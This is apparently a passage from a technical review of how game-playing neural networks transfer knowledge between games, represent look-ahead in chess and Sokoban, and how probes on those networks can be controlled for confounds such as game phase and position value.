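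The shogi results suggest that the benefit can be quite general. After further training, the network from Hasami Shogi won 89% of its shogi games, and the network from Minishogi won 87%. Both had narrower layers than their opponent. With layers of equal width, their win rates were lower but still close to each other, at 67% and 65%. Hasami Shogi has only one type of piece, yet it prepared a network for shogi about as well as Minishogi, a miniature version of shogi, so knowledge of the individual shogi pieces can't explain most of the gain.

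Transferring networks from Diagonal Hex to Hex often hurt performance. On an 11×11 Hex board, the transferred networks won 5% to 29% of their games, even after further training. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for connecting stones are too different, or that the value output transfers badly because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

The geometry makes the first explanation plausible. In Diagonal Hex, two stones connect if they are spaced like the ends of a Hex bridge, and touching stones do not connect. In Hex, a network that has learned this rule will treat solid chains as disconnected and a bridge as a finished connection, although an opponent can still try to break the bridge.

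However, the size of the harm is uncertain. The researchers repeated the tests with equal layer widths, which should have made no difference for Hex and Diagonal Hex because their networks already had the same width. Yet the win rate on 11×11 Hex rose from 15% to 56% for the network copied from 7×7 Diagonal Hex, and from 6% to 42% for the one copied from 11×11 Diagonal Hex. Results evidently vary a great deal between training runs, so a single win rate from this study is weak evidence. The harm is probably real, though, because four of the five copied networks still lost most of their games.

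### The same board with the opposite goal

Hex and Misère Hex offer a cleaner comparison because only the goal differs. Soemers and colleagues obtained these win rates on an 11×11 board:

| Training after copying | Hex to Misère Hex | Misère Hex to Hex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 20 hours | 98% | 45% |
| 20 hours, after resetting the final layers | 93% | 41% |

The 0% win rates are unsurprising. A Hex network gives high probabilities to moves that connect its sides and high values to positions where it is close to connecting. In Misère Hex, connecting loses the game, so the network's policy and value outputs can't be reused without changes.

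The Hex network's earlier layers may still be reusable in Misère Hex, because a player has to know which stones are connected whether they want to complete a connection or avoid one. After training on Misère Hex, the copied Hex network beat the specialist in 98% of games. It still won 93% when the researchers randomized the weights feeding directly into the policy and value outputs before this training. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the earlier layers, as expected if they contain reusable features.

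The experiment does not identify those features, and transfer helped only from Hex to Misère Hex. The benefit also depended heavily on the source network. Networks from 9×9 and 13×13 Hex won 94% and 57% of their Misère Hex games after practice, but the one from 19×19 Hex won only 3%. All three had learned the same rules, so the 19×19 network's failure can't mean that Hex and Misère Hex have no concepts in common. It may have learned too little in 20 hours, because training on a large board is slow. Transfer from Misère Hex to Hex could also have failed to help because some specialists had learned their games better than others.

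### Which layers a new game reuses

A match result doesn't show which parts of a network helped. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, designed a network in which this can be measured. They first train one stack of layers, called a column, on one game. They then freeze its weights and add a new column for the next game. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below it in both columns:

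h_new,i = f(W · h_new,i−1 + U · h_old,i−1)

Here i is the layer, W contains the weights within the new column, and U contains the weights that bring in old features. The function f sets negative numbers to zero. Training can increase weights in U to use an old feature or reduce them to ignore it. The frozen column still plays the old game as well as before.

To measure reuse, Rusu and colleagues calculated how sensitive the network's moves are to each feature. For feature m in column k, the sensitivity is

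F_k(m) = average of (∂ log π(a|s) / ∂ĥ_m)²

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ĥ_m is the feature's activation, rescaled so that layers and columns are comparable. The derivative measures how much the log probability changes when the feature changes slightly. The average covers situations from the new game. Dividing F_k(m) by the sum over all columns gives the column's share, or Average Fisher Sensitivity. If the derivative is always 0.3 for an old feature and 0.1 for its counterpart in the new column, the squares are 0.09 and 0.01, so the old column's share is 90%.

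They checked this measure by adding random noise to one layer at a time until the game score halved. If a little noise was enough, the network depended heavily on that layer. The two methods gave very similar results.

In altered versions of Pong, the pattern of reuse made sense. With the screen flipped horizontally, the new column reused both image-processing layers but largely relearned the next layer, which uses the positions of the paddle and ball to choose actions. With the picture shrunk, the column reused only the first image layer. That layer depended on a single filter, which could detect the ball's motion and the paddle's position in the original, flipped and shrunken games. This filter is reusable, but closer to a motion detector than to a strategic concept.

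Rusu and colleagues then trained columns on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest and tested transfer to 12 other Atari games. They scored each method by its average game score during training, with a new network trained only on the target game set at 100%:

| Method | Median, Pong variants | Median, Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the output layer | 7% | 21% |
| Retrain the whole copied network | 160% | 110% |
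| Add a column to one trained column | 169% | 112% |
| Add a column to one random, frozen column | 131% | 95% |

In Pong, the random column, a control that contained no knowledge of any game, produced nearly half the median gain of a trained column. Part of the benefit therefore came from having extra features. In the other Atari games, a random column did not help, so the gain from trained columns there, though smaller, is better evidence that learned features helped.

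Progressive networks improved performance in eight of the 12 Atari games and reduced it in two. Results were worst when the new column relied entirely on old image features and best when it combined old features with new ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that old features can lead a network quickly to a mediocre strategy, where it gets stuck. A high sensitivity score therefore shows that the network uses an old feature, but not that the feature suits the new game.

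### One network for three board games

In joint training, one network learns all the games from the start, so no weights have to be copied. In *AlphaViT*, Fujita (2024) replaced AlphaZero's convolutional network with a transformer and trained it on Connect Four, Gomoku and Othello together. The network represents each point of the board as a list of numbers and receives an extra input that identifies the game. Training alternates between batches of positions from the three games.

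Fujita compared the joint network with networks of the same design that each learned one game. A version with four transformer layers had these Elo ratings after 1,000 rounds of training, while an eight-layer version had these average ratings late in a longer run:

| Game | One game, four layers | Joint, four layers | One game, eight layers | Joint, eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1846 | 1950 | 1915 | 1909 |
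| Gomoku | 1966 | 2024 | 1804 | 1947 |
| Othello | 2017 | 1910 | 1942 | 1883 |

One network can evidently learn all three games without becoming much weaker at any of them, but the results are poor evidence that training on one game improves play in another. Joint training lowered the Othello rating in both versions of the network and raised the Connect Four rating only in the smaller one. The Gomoku rating rose in both, but the gain in the four-layer version was within the margin of error.

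The Gomoku gain could also have arisen without shared concepts, because learning other games may have kept the network from adapting too closely to its recent Gomoku games. Networks trained only on Gomoku became weaker after about 1,000 rounds, which Fujita attributes to possible overfitting, while the joint networks stayed stable.

Joint training did not reliably make the network more adaptable either. On a 6×6 Othello board, which neither network had seen in training, the four-layer network trained only on 8×8 Othello was rated 1819. The joint network was rated 1090, not far above the 874 of a player that moved at random. On a 6×6 Gomoku board, the two types of network were about equally strong.

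Like the network of Schultz and colleagues, this one could process the games largely separately, and measuring its playing strength can't show whether it does. In MetaOthello, by contrast, researchers probed jointly trained networks and found shared board directions, though only for close variants of one game.

### Atari games and generalist agents

According to Rusu and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned Actor-Mimic, an early multi-game Atari network, on new games and found that it learned some of them faster but not others. Multi-Game Decision Transformers later used 41 Atari games for training and held out five, according to Luo and colleagues. Held-out games let researchers test whether a network learns new games more easily, separately from how well it plays the games it trained on.

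The generalist agents of 2025 and 2026 cover many more games. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent from ByteDance that plays every game with ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs. In 3D browser games that were absent from its training, the agent performed almost as well as people new to the game. *NitroGen* reports that its network's success rate in unseen games was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a network trained from scratch. A rise from 25% to 38% would be an example of such a gain.

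*D2E* (2025) compares joint and single-game training more directly, though its model doesn't play. It infers the player's key presses and mouse movements from recordings. One model trained on several games performed strongly against specialists, each trained on a single game, for six of those games. In Battlefield 6, a shooter not in its training data, it inferred keyboard inputs with 63% accuracy, at least as well as a specialist. Since many shooters use similar controls, this result may reflect knowledge of the controls more than understanding of the game.

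*GameWAM* (2026) took an agent trained on Minecraft and tested it in VoxeLibre, a similar game, without further training, using a fixed program to translate the controls. The agent succeeded in 85% of attempts to chop down a tree and 80% of attempts to place a block, but only 10% of attempts to kill a cow. The paper calls this a diagnostic test and does not claim that the agent would transfer to very different games. Moving towards a tree and holding down a button works almost the same way in both games, so the agent could succeed at chopping down trees without using an abstract concept.

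General-purpose models can also perform very unevenly across games. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.41 across five test games in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), but scored 0.84 in one and 0.15 in another. An average like this can hide that the skills needed in one game are missing or useless in another.

### When many tasks require the same factors

There is also a mathematical argument that joint training should produce shared representations. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a version of it for a system that answers several yes/no questions about the same hidden state.

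The state x consists of D numbers, or factors. The system receives repeated noisy measurements of x, which an unknown function may have scrambled without losing information. Task i asks whether

cᵢ · x > bᵢ

The list cᵢ and the number bᵢ define a flat boundary that divides the possible states into "yes" and "no". For every task, the system must give the correct probability of "yes" given the measurements so far.

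The proof works because each probability gives the distance from the best estimate of x to a boundary. An answer of 50% means that the estimate lies on the boundary, and an answer of 84% means that it lies one unit of uncertainty inside the "yes" region. Enough distances from different boundaries determine the estimate.

Suppose there are two factors, x₁ and x₂. The first task is to judge whether x₁ > 0, and the second is to judge whether 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ > 0. The remaining uncertainty is 0.4. If the system answers 84% and 50%, the first answer implies x₁ = 0.4. The second implies 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8x₂ = 0, so x₂ = −0.3. The two answers together therefore determine x₂, even though neither task is to estimate it.

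The theorem therefore requires at least as many tasks as factors, and boundaries that together cover all D dimensions. It also requires noise, because without it every answer would be 0% or 100%, which shows which side of the boundary x is on but not how far away it is. Under these conditions, the system's internal state must contain the best estimate of x. If the output function has the usual S shape, a linear probe can recover this estimate almost exactly. With random boundaries and many more tasks than factors, the directions representing the factors are also at right angles to each other.

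Vafidis and colleagues found such representations in trained recurrent networks and transformers, including when the networks learned the tasks in alternation. They also showed that the result degrades gradually if the answers contain independent errors, so it does not require perfect performance.

The theorem applies poorly to a network that learns chess and Hex, because it requires all tasks to concern the same hidden state and a chess position is not also a Hex position. To apply it, a researcher would first have to assume that both games depend on the same small set of factors, which is the point in dispute. Three games also provide few tasks if each contributes only the prediction of who will win. The policy output provides many more tasks, but the boundaries between their answers may not be flat in any common space.

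The theorem is more relevant when a network must answer several questions about the same position. Training a network to predict who wins from one board position under the rules of Hex, Misère Hex and many other connection games would favor representing the factors that those rules share. Fujita's network is not trained this way, because each position belongs to one named game.

### What successful and failed transfer leave open

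Transfer can succeed because the copied weights are a good starting point for learning in general. The network trained on Hasami Shogi improved at shogi about as much as the one trained on Minishogi, although its training involved only one type of piece. Filters that detect the edge of the board, adjacent stones or a piece's owner would also help in many games without representing anything as specific as a threat.

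Researchers can separate these possibilities by varying the source game. To test whether Hex networks transfer a concept of connection to Misère Hex, for example, they could also copy a network trained for the same number of rounds on a line-completion game that uses the same board. If this network improved just as much as the Hex network, generic board filters or a good starting point would be enough to explain the result. If the Hex network improved more, connection would be a more plausible explanation, though other features specific to Hex could still be responsible.

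Failed transfer is just as ambiguous. Soemers and colleagues copied networks between square and hexagonal boards for Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece across the board. Without further training, each network won less than 3% of its games. The rules and the goal are essentially the same on both boards, so the networks presumably need many of the same concepts. After 20 hours of further training, a network from the smallest hexagonal board won 95% of its games on the standard square board.

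The way Ludii stores hexagonal boards may explain part of the initial failure. Ludii gives each distinct horizontal and vertical coordinate its own column or row (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames*). Rows of hexagons are offset by half a cell, so neighbours in the same row end up two columns apart. A filter that detects adjacent pieces on a square board will check the wrong positions for them. The network may have a usable concept of a blocked or protected piece but no longer receive the input needed to apply it.

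A researcher could test whether a particular concept contributed to a successful transfer by finding the concept's direction in the source network and removing it before training on the new game. If the copied network then lost its advantage, and removing other directions of similar importance didn't have the same effect, the concept would probably be part of what transferred. None of these transfer studies included this test.

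## Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

Concepts such as threat or connection depend on what is on the board, so they are hard to define across dissimilar games. An agent's future moves are easier to define because every game longer than one move has them. A network that represents moves it will make later and uses them to choose its next move is looking ahead without an external search. Researchers have found such representations in a chess network and in agents that play Sokoban, a one-player puzzle about pushing boxes.

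### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program similar to AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied its network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares.

The researchers needed positions in which the right move depends on what happens later. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. The player makes the first and third moves of that line, and the opponent makes the second. The researchers kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50% probability and a much smaller chess network gave each at most 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one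 of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

Jenner and colleagues looked for where the network stores information about later moves by copying activations from one position into another, a method called activation patching. They paired each puzzle with a copy that had one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that made Leela give up the winning move but barely affected the small network, so that the difference would matter mainly to a network that looks further ahead. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered copy, and let the remaining layers run. If the winning move became less likely, the original activations on that square held information Leela needed to choose it.

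They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the winning move. The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the last layers. In between, the square where the third move lands became important (h4 in the example, where the rook lands). Swapping that square's activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 other squares averaged 0.55.

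One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's square. A head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which control how much one square's activations draw on another's. Setting the single weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

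Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers selected the heads that match the type of piece making that move and blocked them from passing on information from the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

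Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. Unlike a linear probe, it compares two squares. It gives each square y the score

(U·h_y) · (V·h_t)

where h_y is the list of activations for y, h_t is the list for the square t where the first move lands, and U and V are learned tables that shorten each list to 32 numbers. A further function turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In a toy case with two candidate squares, suppose the shortened lists are (1, 2) for t, (2, 1) for h4 and (1, 0) for the other candidate. The scores are 4 and 1, so h4 gets a probability of 95%.

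The probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The small network, which has learned some chess but can't solve these puzzles, would be a stricter control than the random network.

### Longer lines and overridden solutions

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. In the other 17% of the selected puzzles, most of the effects were weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 had less effect than the other 4,095 combined.

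In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and confirmed that the mechanism depends on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. Cruz also found traces of the player's fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. In 609 puzzles with two possible lines of play, disturbing the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other.

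The network may compute the right line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output layers to the activations at each earlier layer to see what move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and got similar results. The third move's square still mattered, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved.

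The last layers seem to favour safe moves over sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations at layer 13 towards giving less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

### Planned routes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in simulator or search. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one step to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 activations for every square of the 8×8 grid, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each action. The agent solves 97.3% of levels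 it has not seen before.

Bush and colleagues defined two concepts for each square: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either can also be "never". The researchers can assign these labels only after watching the agent finish the level, so the labels depend on the agent as well as the position. Linear probes that read only the 32 activations at a square predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the board directly. Together, the predictions form arrows that usually trace routes from boxes to targets.

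To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and an arrow to the start of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

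Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent of the same design and tested it on harder levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations to redirect a box worked in 49.3% of cases. Some pushes would have made the level unsolvable immediately, so they also counted a success if they could redirect the box in any of the three other directions, which raised the rate to 82.5%. The probe for the agent's own steps was fairly accurate, but changing the activations to alter its prediction changed the agent's next move as intended only 7.1% of the time.

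Extra computing time improves the agent's plan. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes the probes decoded became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The agent sometimes walks in a loop early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of these loops, which suggests that most of them give the agent more time to compute.

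### How the Sokoban network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later showed that the plan can be read without a probe. A channel has one activation at each square, and many channels each correspond to a single direction. A high value in a "right" channel at a square means a box there will go right.

The Sokoban network's filters build a route in stages. Some filters mark the first push next to a box and the last push next to a target. Others extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. In an idealised corridor of five squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, the first filters put "right" arrows on squares 1 and 4. The next pass adds arrows on squares 2 and 3, completing the route. At a wall, the filters produce negative values, which spread back along the route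 and erase it. If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

To test this account, the researchers erased what the network had carried over from earlier steps in the 59 channels that hold routes. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

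Whether this process counts as search depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search from both ends at once. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues reserved the word for generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and they concluded with low confidence that the agent does not do this. The filters partly fit this definition. They can keep two routes active and then suppress one, but a short route tends to win because it connects first, not because the network has calculated that it is shorter.

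### A shared function without a shared code

In both games, information about a later move helps determine the next one, so the two networks share a function. They differ in how they represent and compute it:

| | Leela | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is represented | Squares where the player's next few moves land, up to about the seventh move | Direction of the next push or step at each square, often dozens of steps ahead |
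| How researchers read it | A probe that compares two squares | A linear probe at one square, or a single channel |
| How the network computes it | Attention heads that link distant squares, in one pass through 15 layers | Small filters that extend routes square by square, over repeated passes |
| What interventions do | Removing the information makes the winning move less likely | Adding arrows makes the agent take a different route |

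The Sokoban network records a route as an arrow on each square a piece leaves, while Leela stores moves by the square where they land. Both codes can describe the same route, but they run into different problems. A single arrow can't record both pushes when two boxes will cross one square in different directions, and the Sokoban network has separate long-term channels that hold the later push. Leela's code could cause problems when several moves land on the same square, and Cruz found that different attention heads matter in those puzzles.

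Researchers can't simply rotate the Sokoban network's directions onto Leela's, as they did with variants of Othello, because the two probes produce different things. The Sokoban probe gives a direction for "push right", while the Leela probe gives a rule for comparing two squares and no direction for "third move".

The one broad similarity between the algorithms is that both pass information backwards from a later event. In Leela, information moves from the square of the third move to the square of the first, and in Sokoban it moves from the target towards the box. But Leela's attention head can move information across the whole board in one layer, while the Sokoban filters reach only nearby squares and must be applied repeatedly. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know Leela's complete algorithm, so the two could still prove more similar.

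The interventions also differ. In Sokoban, researchers wrote a new plan into the network, and the agent followed it. The Leela experiments mostly damaged the existing plan, although Cruz's puzzles with two lines come closer to the Sokoban intervention. A matching chess experiment would write a different third move into Leela's activations and check whether its first move changed to prepare for it.

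### Planning or learned patterns

A sceptic could say that neither network looks ahead. In the knight sacrifice, Leela might have learned the whole arrangement as one pattern, in which g6 and h4 are both important, without working through the moves in order. The dependence on puzzle type fits this reading, as does some work on other chess networks. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which imitates human players at a chosen rating. At higher ratings, the attention heads that influence a move lie deeper in the network. This shift was about the same for mate in three as for mate in one, though one might expect it to be larger for mate in three if longer solutions required more steps of calculation. This is only indirect evidence, since Litman measured how depth changes with rating, not how much depth each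 puzzle needs.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network down into features for piece movements, captures and mating threats. The network processes its candidate moves along largely separate pathways, which agrees with Cruz's finding that it considers several lines. But a network can consider several first moves without looking beyond any of them. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate only 28.8% probability and ranked a different move higher, apparently because it overestimated a defensive problem.

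The experiment with piece-movement heads is the best evidence against the view that the chess network only matches patterns, because the network used the moves a piece could make from a square it had not yet reached. Cruz's finding that the same head also matters for the fifth and seventh moves is further evidence against that view. Neither result rules out a large collection of patterns that each cover a few moves.

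The Sokoban evidence is stronger. The network's filters apply the same rule at every square, so they can build routes through layouts the agent has never seen. After replacing the output layers, which only accept the original board size, Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve some much larger levels, though only 64 of the 484 in which both sides were longer than 10 squares. In simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards. In the later study, they made the filters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the agent solved a 40×40 level. A network that had only memorised routes would probably not improve in this way.

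However, these results don't show that the mechanism is general. The filters encode how boxes move in Sokoban and wouldn't work for a chess bishop. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the chess and Sokoban findings as task-specific and limited to a fixed horizon. Both networks are task-specific, but the fixed horizon fits Leela better, because the Sokoban plan can cover the rest of the level.

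### Go, Othello and Atari

Similar tests on Go, Othello or full Atari games do not seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of the Go program Leela Zero that decoded predictions from intermediate layers but only measured how far they diverged. The Othello-GPT experiments, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, concern the current board. That network was trained on random games and had no future moves of its own to plan, so looking ahead would have been of little use.

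The closest case to Atari is a preliminary test by Bush and colleagues on Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts. They used the same type of network as in Sokoban, but found little sign of the concept they had decoded there, the direction from which the agent will next enter each square. Probes did better when the label covered only the next 16 steps, and best when it ignored direction. The decoded routes often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost, and they changed more than the routes in Sokoban, perhaps because moving ghosts make distant steps hard to predict. Because the type of network was the same, the difference probably comes from the game. For Breakout, which is an Atari game, Bush and colleagues suggest probing for the bricks that the agent will remove with its next ten hits.

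## Ruling out explanations other than a shared concept

Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe for "can win at once" on chess positions, and it also works on Hex positions. The two games may share a concept, but the probe could be responding to something else they have in common, such as the stage of the game, the encoding of the board, its shape, or the network's estimate of who is winning. The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of reading the concept from the network, or the researcher may have picked the best match out of thousands. Each of these explanations can be tested with a control, but every control has weaknesses.

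### A probe that only detects late positions

Immediate wins are rare early in a game and common near the end. Suppose that in both games half of the positions are late, and that a win is available in 40% of late positions and 5% of early ones. Out of 1,000 positions, that gives:

| | Win available | No win available |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 200 | 300 |
| Early | 25 | 475 |

A detector that only measures how late a position is could label every late position a win. It would catch 200 of the 225 wins (89%) and correctly reject 475 of the 775 other positions (61%). The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 75%. Because the proportions are the same in both games, the detector would also score 75% in the second game, so it would look like a probe that transfers perfectly.

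Matching the positions for phase exposes a detector that responds to the phase of the game rather than to wins. Within each phase, the researcher keeps equal numbers of positions with and without a win, 200 of each from the late positions and 25 of each from the early ones. The detector still catches 89% of the wins, but it now rejects only 25 of the 225 positions without a win (11%), so its balanced accuracy falls to 50%, whereas a probe that detected wins would keep its score.

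Networks have easy access to the phase of the game. McGrath and colleagues list a counter of all moves played among AlphaZero's inputs. Pálsson describes how Stockfish's network sends each position through one of eight sub-networks, depending on how many pieces are left. Karvonen and colleagues show how much phase can inflate a score. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the first layer of a chess network whose input is written moves. Linear probes find very little information about the board in that layer. The autoencoder's board reconstruction score was 0.01 when they ignored pieces on their starting squares and 0.52 when they counted them. Early in a game, the number of moves played is enough to guess where most pieces stand.

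A split into "early" and "late" is too coarse for a real study, because wins also become more common within the late phase. Matching on the exact number of moves works better but discards more data. The researcher also has to define phase for each game. In chess, it could be the number of moves played or the number of pieces left, and a position can be early by one measure and late by the other.

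Shuffling the labels within each phase controls for phase without discarding data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict success from a language model's internal states at different points in its reasoning. Success is more likely at some points than at others, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far the reasoning has progressed. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same point, which preserves each point's success rate but makes the individual labels random. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 comparisons. Their ROC AUC was higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. In the example above, a probe fitted on shuffled labels would reach 75%, so only a higher score would be evidence that a probe had detected information about wins.

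### Input format and board shape

Two networks' representations can also match because programmers prepared their inputs the same way. AlphaZero's program, for example, turns the chessboard around when Black is to move, so the pieces of the player to move always start on the same side. If another game uses this convention, a direction for "my pieces are far advanced" could match in both games even if the networks share no concept of winning.

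The simplest check is to fit a probe on the raw input, as McGrath and colleagues did as a control in chess, and test whether it also transfers between games. A stricter check is to change the encoding of one game and train the network again. MetaOthello did this with its Iago variant, which scrambles the tokens, and the board directions still matched after a rotation. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and a probe that stops transferring may have relied on the original encoding or may only need a rotation.

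Board shape may explain some of the probes' success with ladders in the Hex study. Lovering and colleagues shuffled the cells in the same way on every control board, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. Probes did much worse on these boards for most concepts but still did well for ladders. Lovering and colleagues tentatively attribute this to ladders running along the edges, where few arrangements are possible. A probe can learn which cells tend to be occupied without recognising a ladder.

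"Can win at once" carries the same risk. In Breakthrough, a typical immediate win has a piece one step from the far row. A researcher can counter this by including positions that have the same cells occupied but no immediate win, for example with the advanced piece blocked. Scrambling the board is less informative, because the network was never trained on anything like a scrambled position and may process it badly. The control score would then be low, and the real probe would look more selective than it is.

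### Positions with the same value

An available win is always good for the player to move, so a probe for it may only detect that this player is winning. Matching positions by game phase doesn't solve this, because late positions with an immediate win also have higher values on average than late positions without one.

The researcher can instead compare immediate wins with positions the network rates just as highly but that take longer to win. In chess, these could be mates in two. In Hex, they could be positions with two gaps left in the chain, each of which the player can close in two ways. The accuracy of a detector that tracks only value would then fall to 50%.

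Positions with nearly equal value outputs can still be poorly matched. If the network applies tanh to an internal estimate, estimates of 2.5 and 5 produce values of 0.987 and 0.9999, but a probe that reads earlier activations could easily distinguish them. The researcher should therefore match positions on their estimates before tanh is applied.

Minimally different pairs of positions control for many factors at once. The researcher takes a Hex position with an immediate win and moves one stone so that the win disappears. Both positions have the same number of stones and nearly the same board. The probe passes if it gives a higher reading to the position with the win. A probe that detects only how far the game has progressed gives both positions the same reading, so it does no better than chance.

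However, moving the stone usually changes the value as well, so such pairs don't replace matching on value. Some concepts are tightly linked, as in McGrath and colleagues' example of a queen that shields its king from attack and so cannot move to avoid capture without leaving the king in check. An edited position may also be impossible to reach in a real game, and a probe could learn to recognise the editing. To prevent that, the edit should create the win in half of the pairs and destroy it in the other half.

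### Removing phase or value from the activations

Another method keeps the same positions but subtracts from the activations whatever game phase or position value can predict. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that this kind of correction changes what the researcher is measuring. If a concept is correlated with phase, removing everything that phase predicts also removes part of the concept.

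In the example, phase predicts 0.40 for every late position and 0.05 for every early one. After subtraction, the label is 0.60 for a late win and 0.95 for an early win, so the same concept now has different strengths in the two phases. Subtraction also removes about 18% of the variance in the original label. A lower score afterward therefore doesn't prove that the probe was detecting phase. The paper recommends including the confounder as an additional input when fitting the model, so that the model can estimate the two effects separately.

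Removal can also be incomplete, because other directions may still carry information about phase after a researcher deletes one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information, and that the probe has to be fitted again afterwards. Singh and colleagues did this in Othello-GPT, where their original probes identified the contents of squares with 99.4% accuracy after layer 5. They deleted each probe's directions and fitted a new probe on the same 50,000 games. They concluded that the network has no second linear copy of the board, because accuracy fell to 33%, the same as guessing at random among three answers. That is surprisingly low, since always guessing a square's most common content would usually do better, but it gives no sign of a second copy.

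Success on one layer is inconclusive. Pálsson's thesis cites studies in which later layers recovered information that researchers had removed, and others in which removal left part of a concept behind and damaged unrelated features.

### Random labels and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn a task itself, even when the network's activations do little to represent the concept being probed. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a score called selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which Lovering and colleagues later adapted for Hex. Hewitt and Liang probed a language model for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with each word.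 Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could also memorise most of the random labels. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

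The method doesn't carry over directly to games, because most chess positions don't recur the way words do. If every position had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new positions, and the control would score 50% however flexible the probe was. The random labels therefore have to depend on something that does recur, such as the number of pieces on the board. For example, all positions with 17 pieces might be labeled "yes" and all those with 18 "no".

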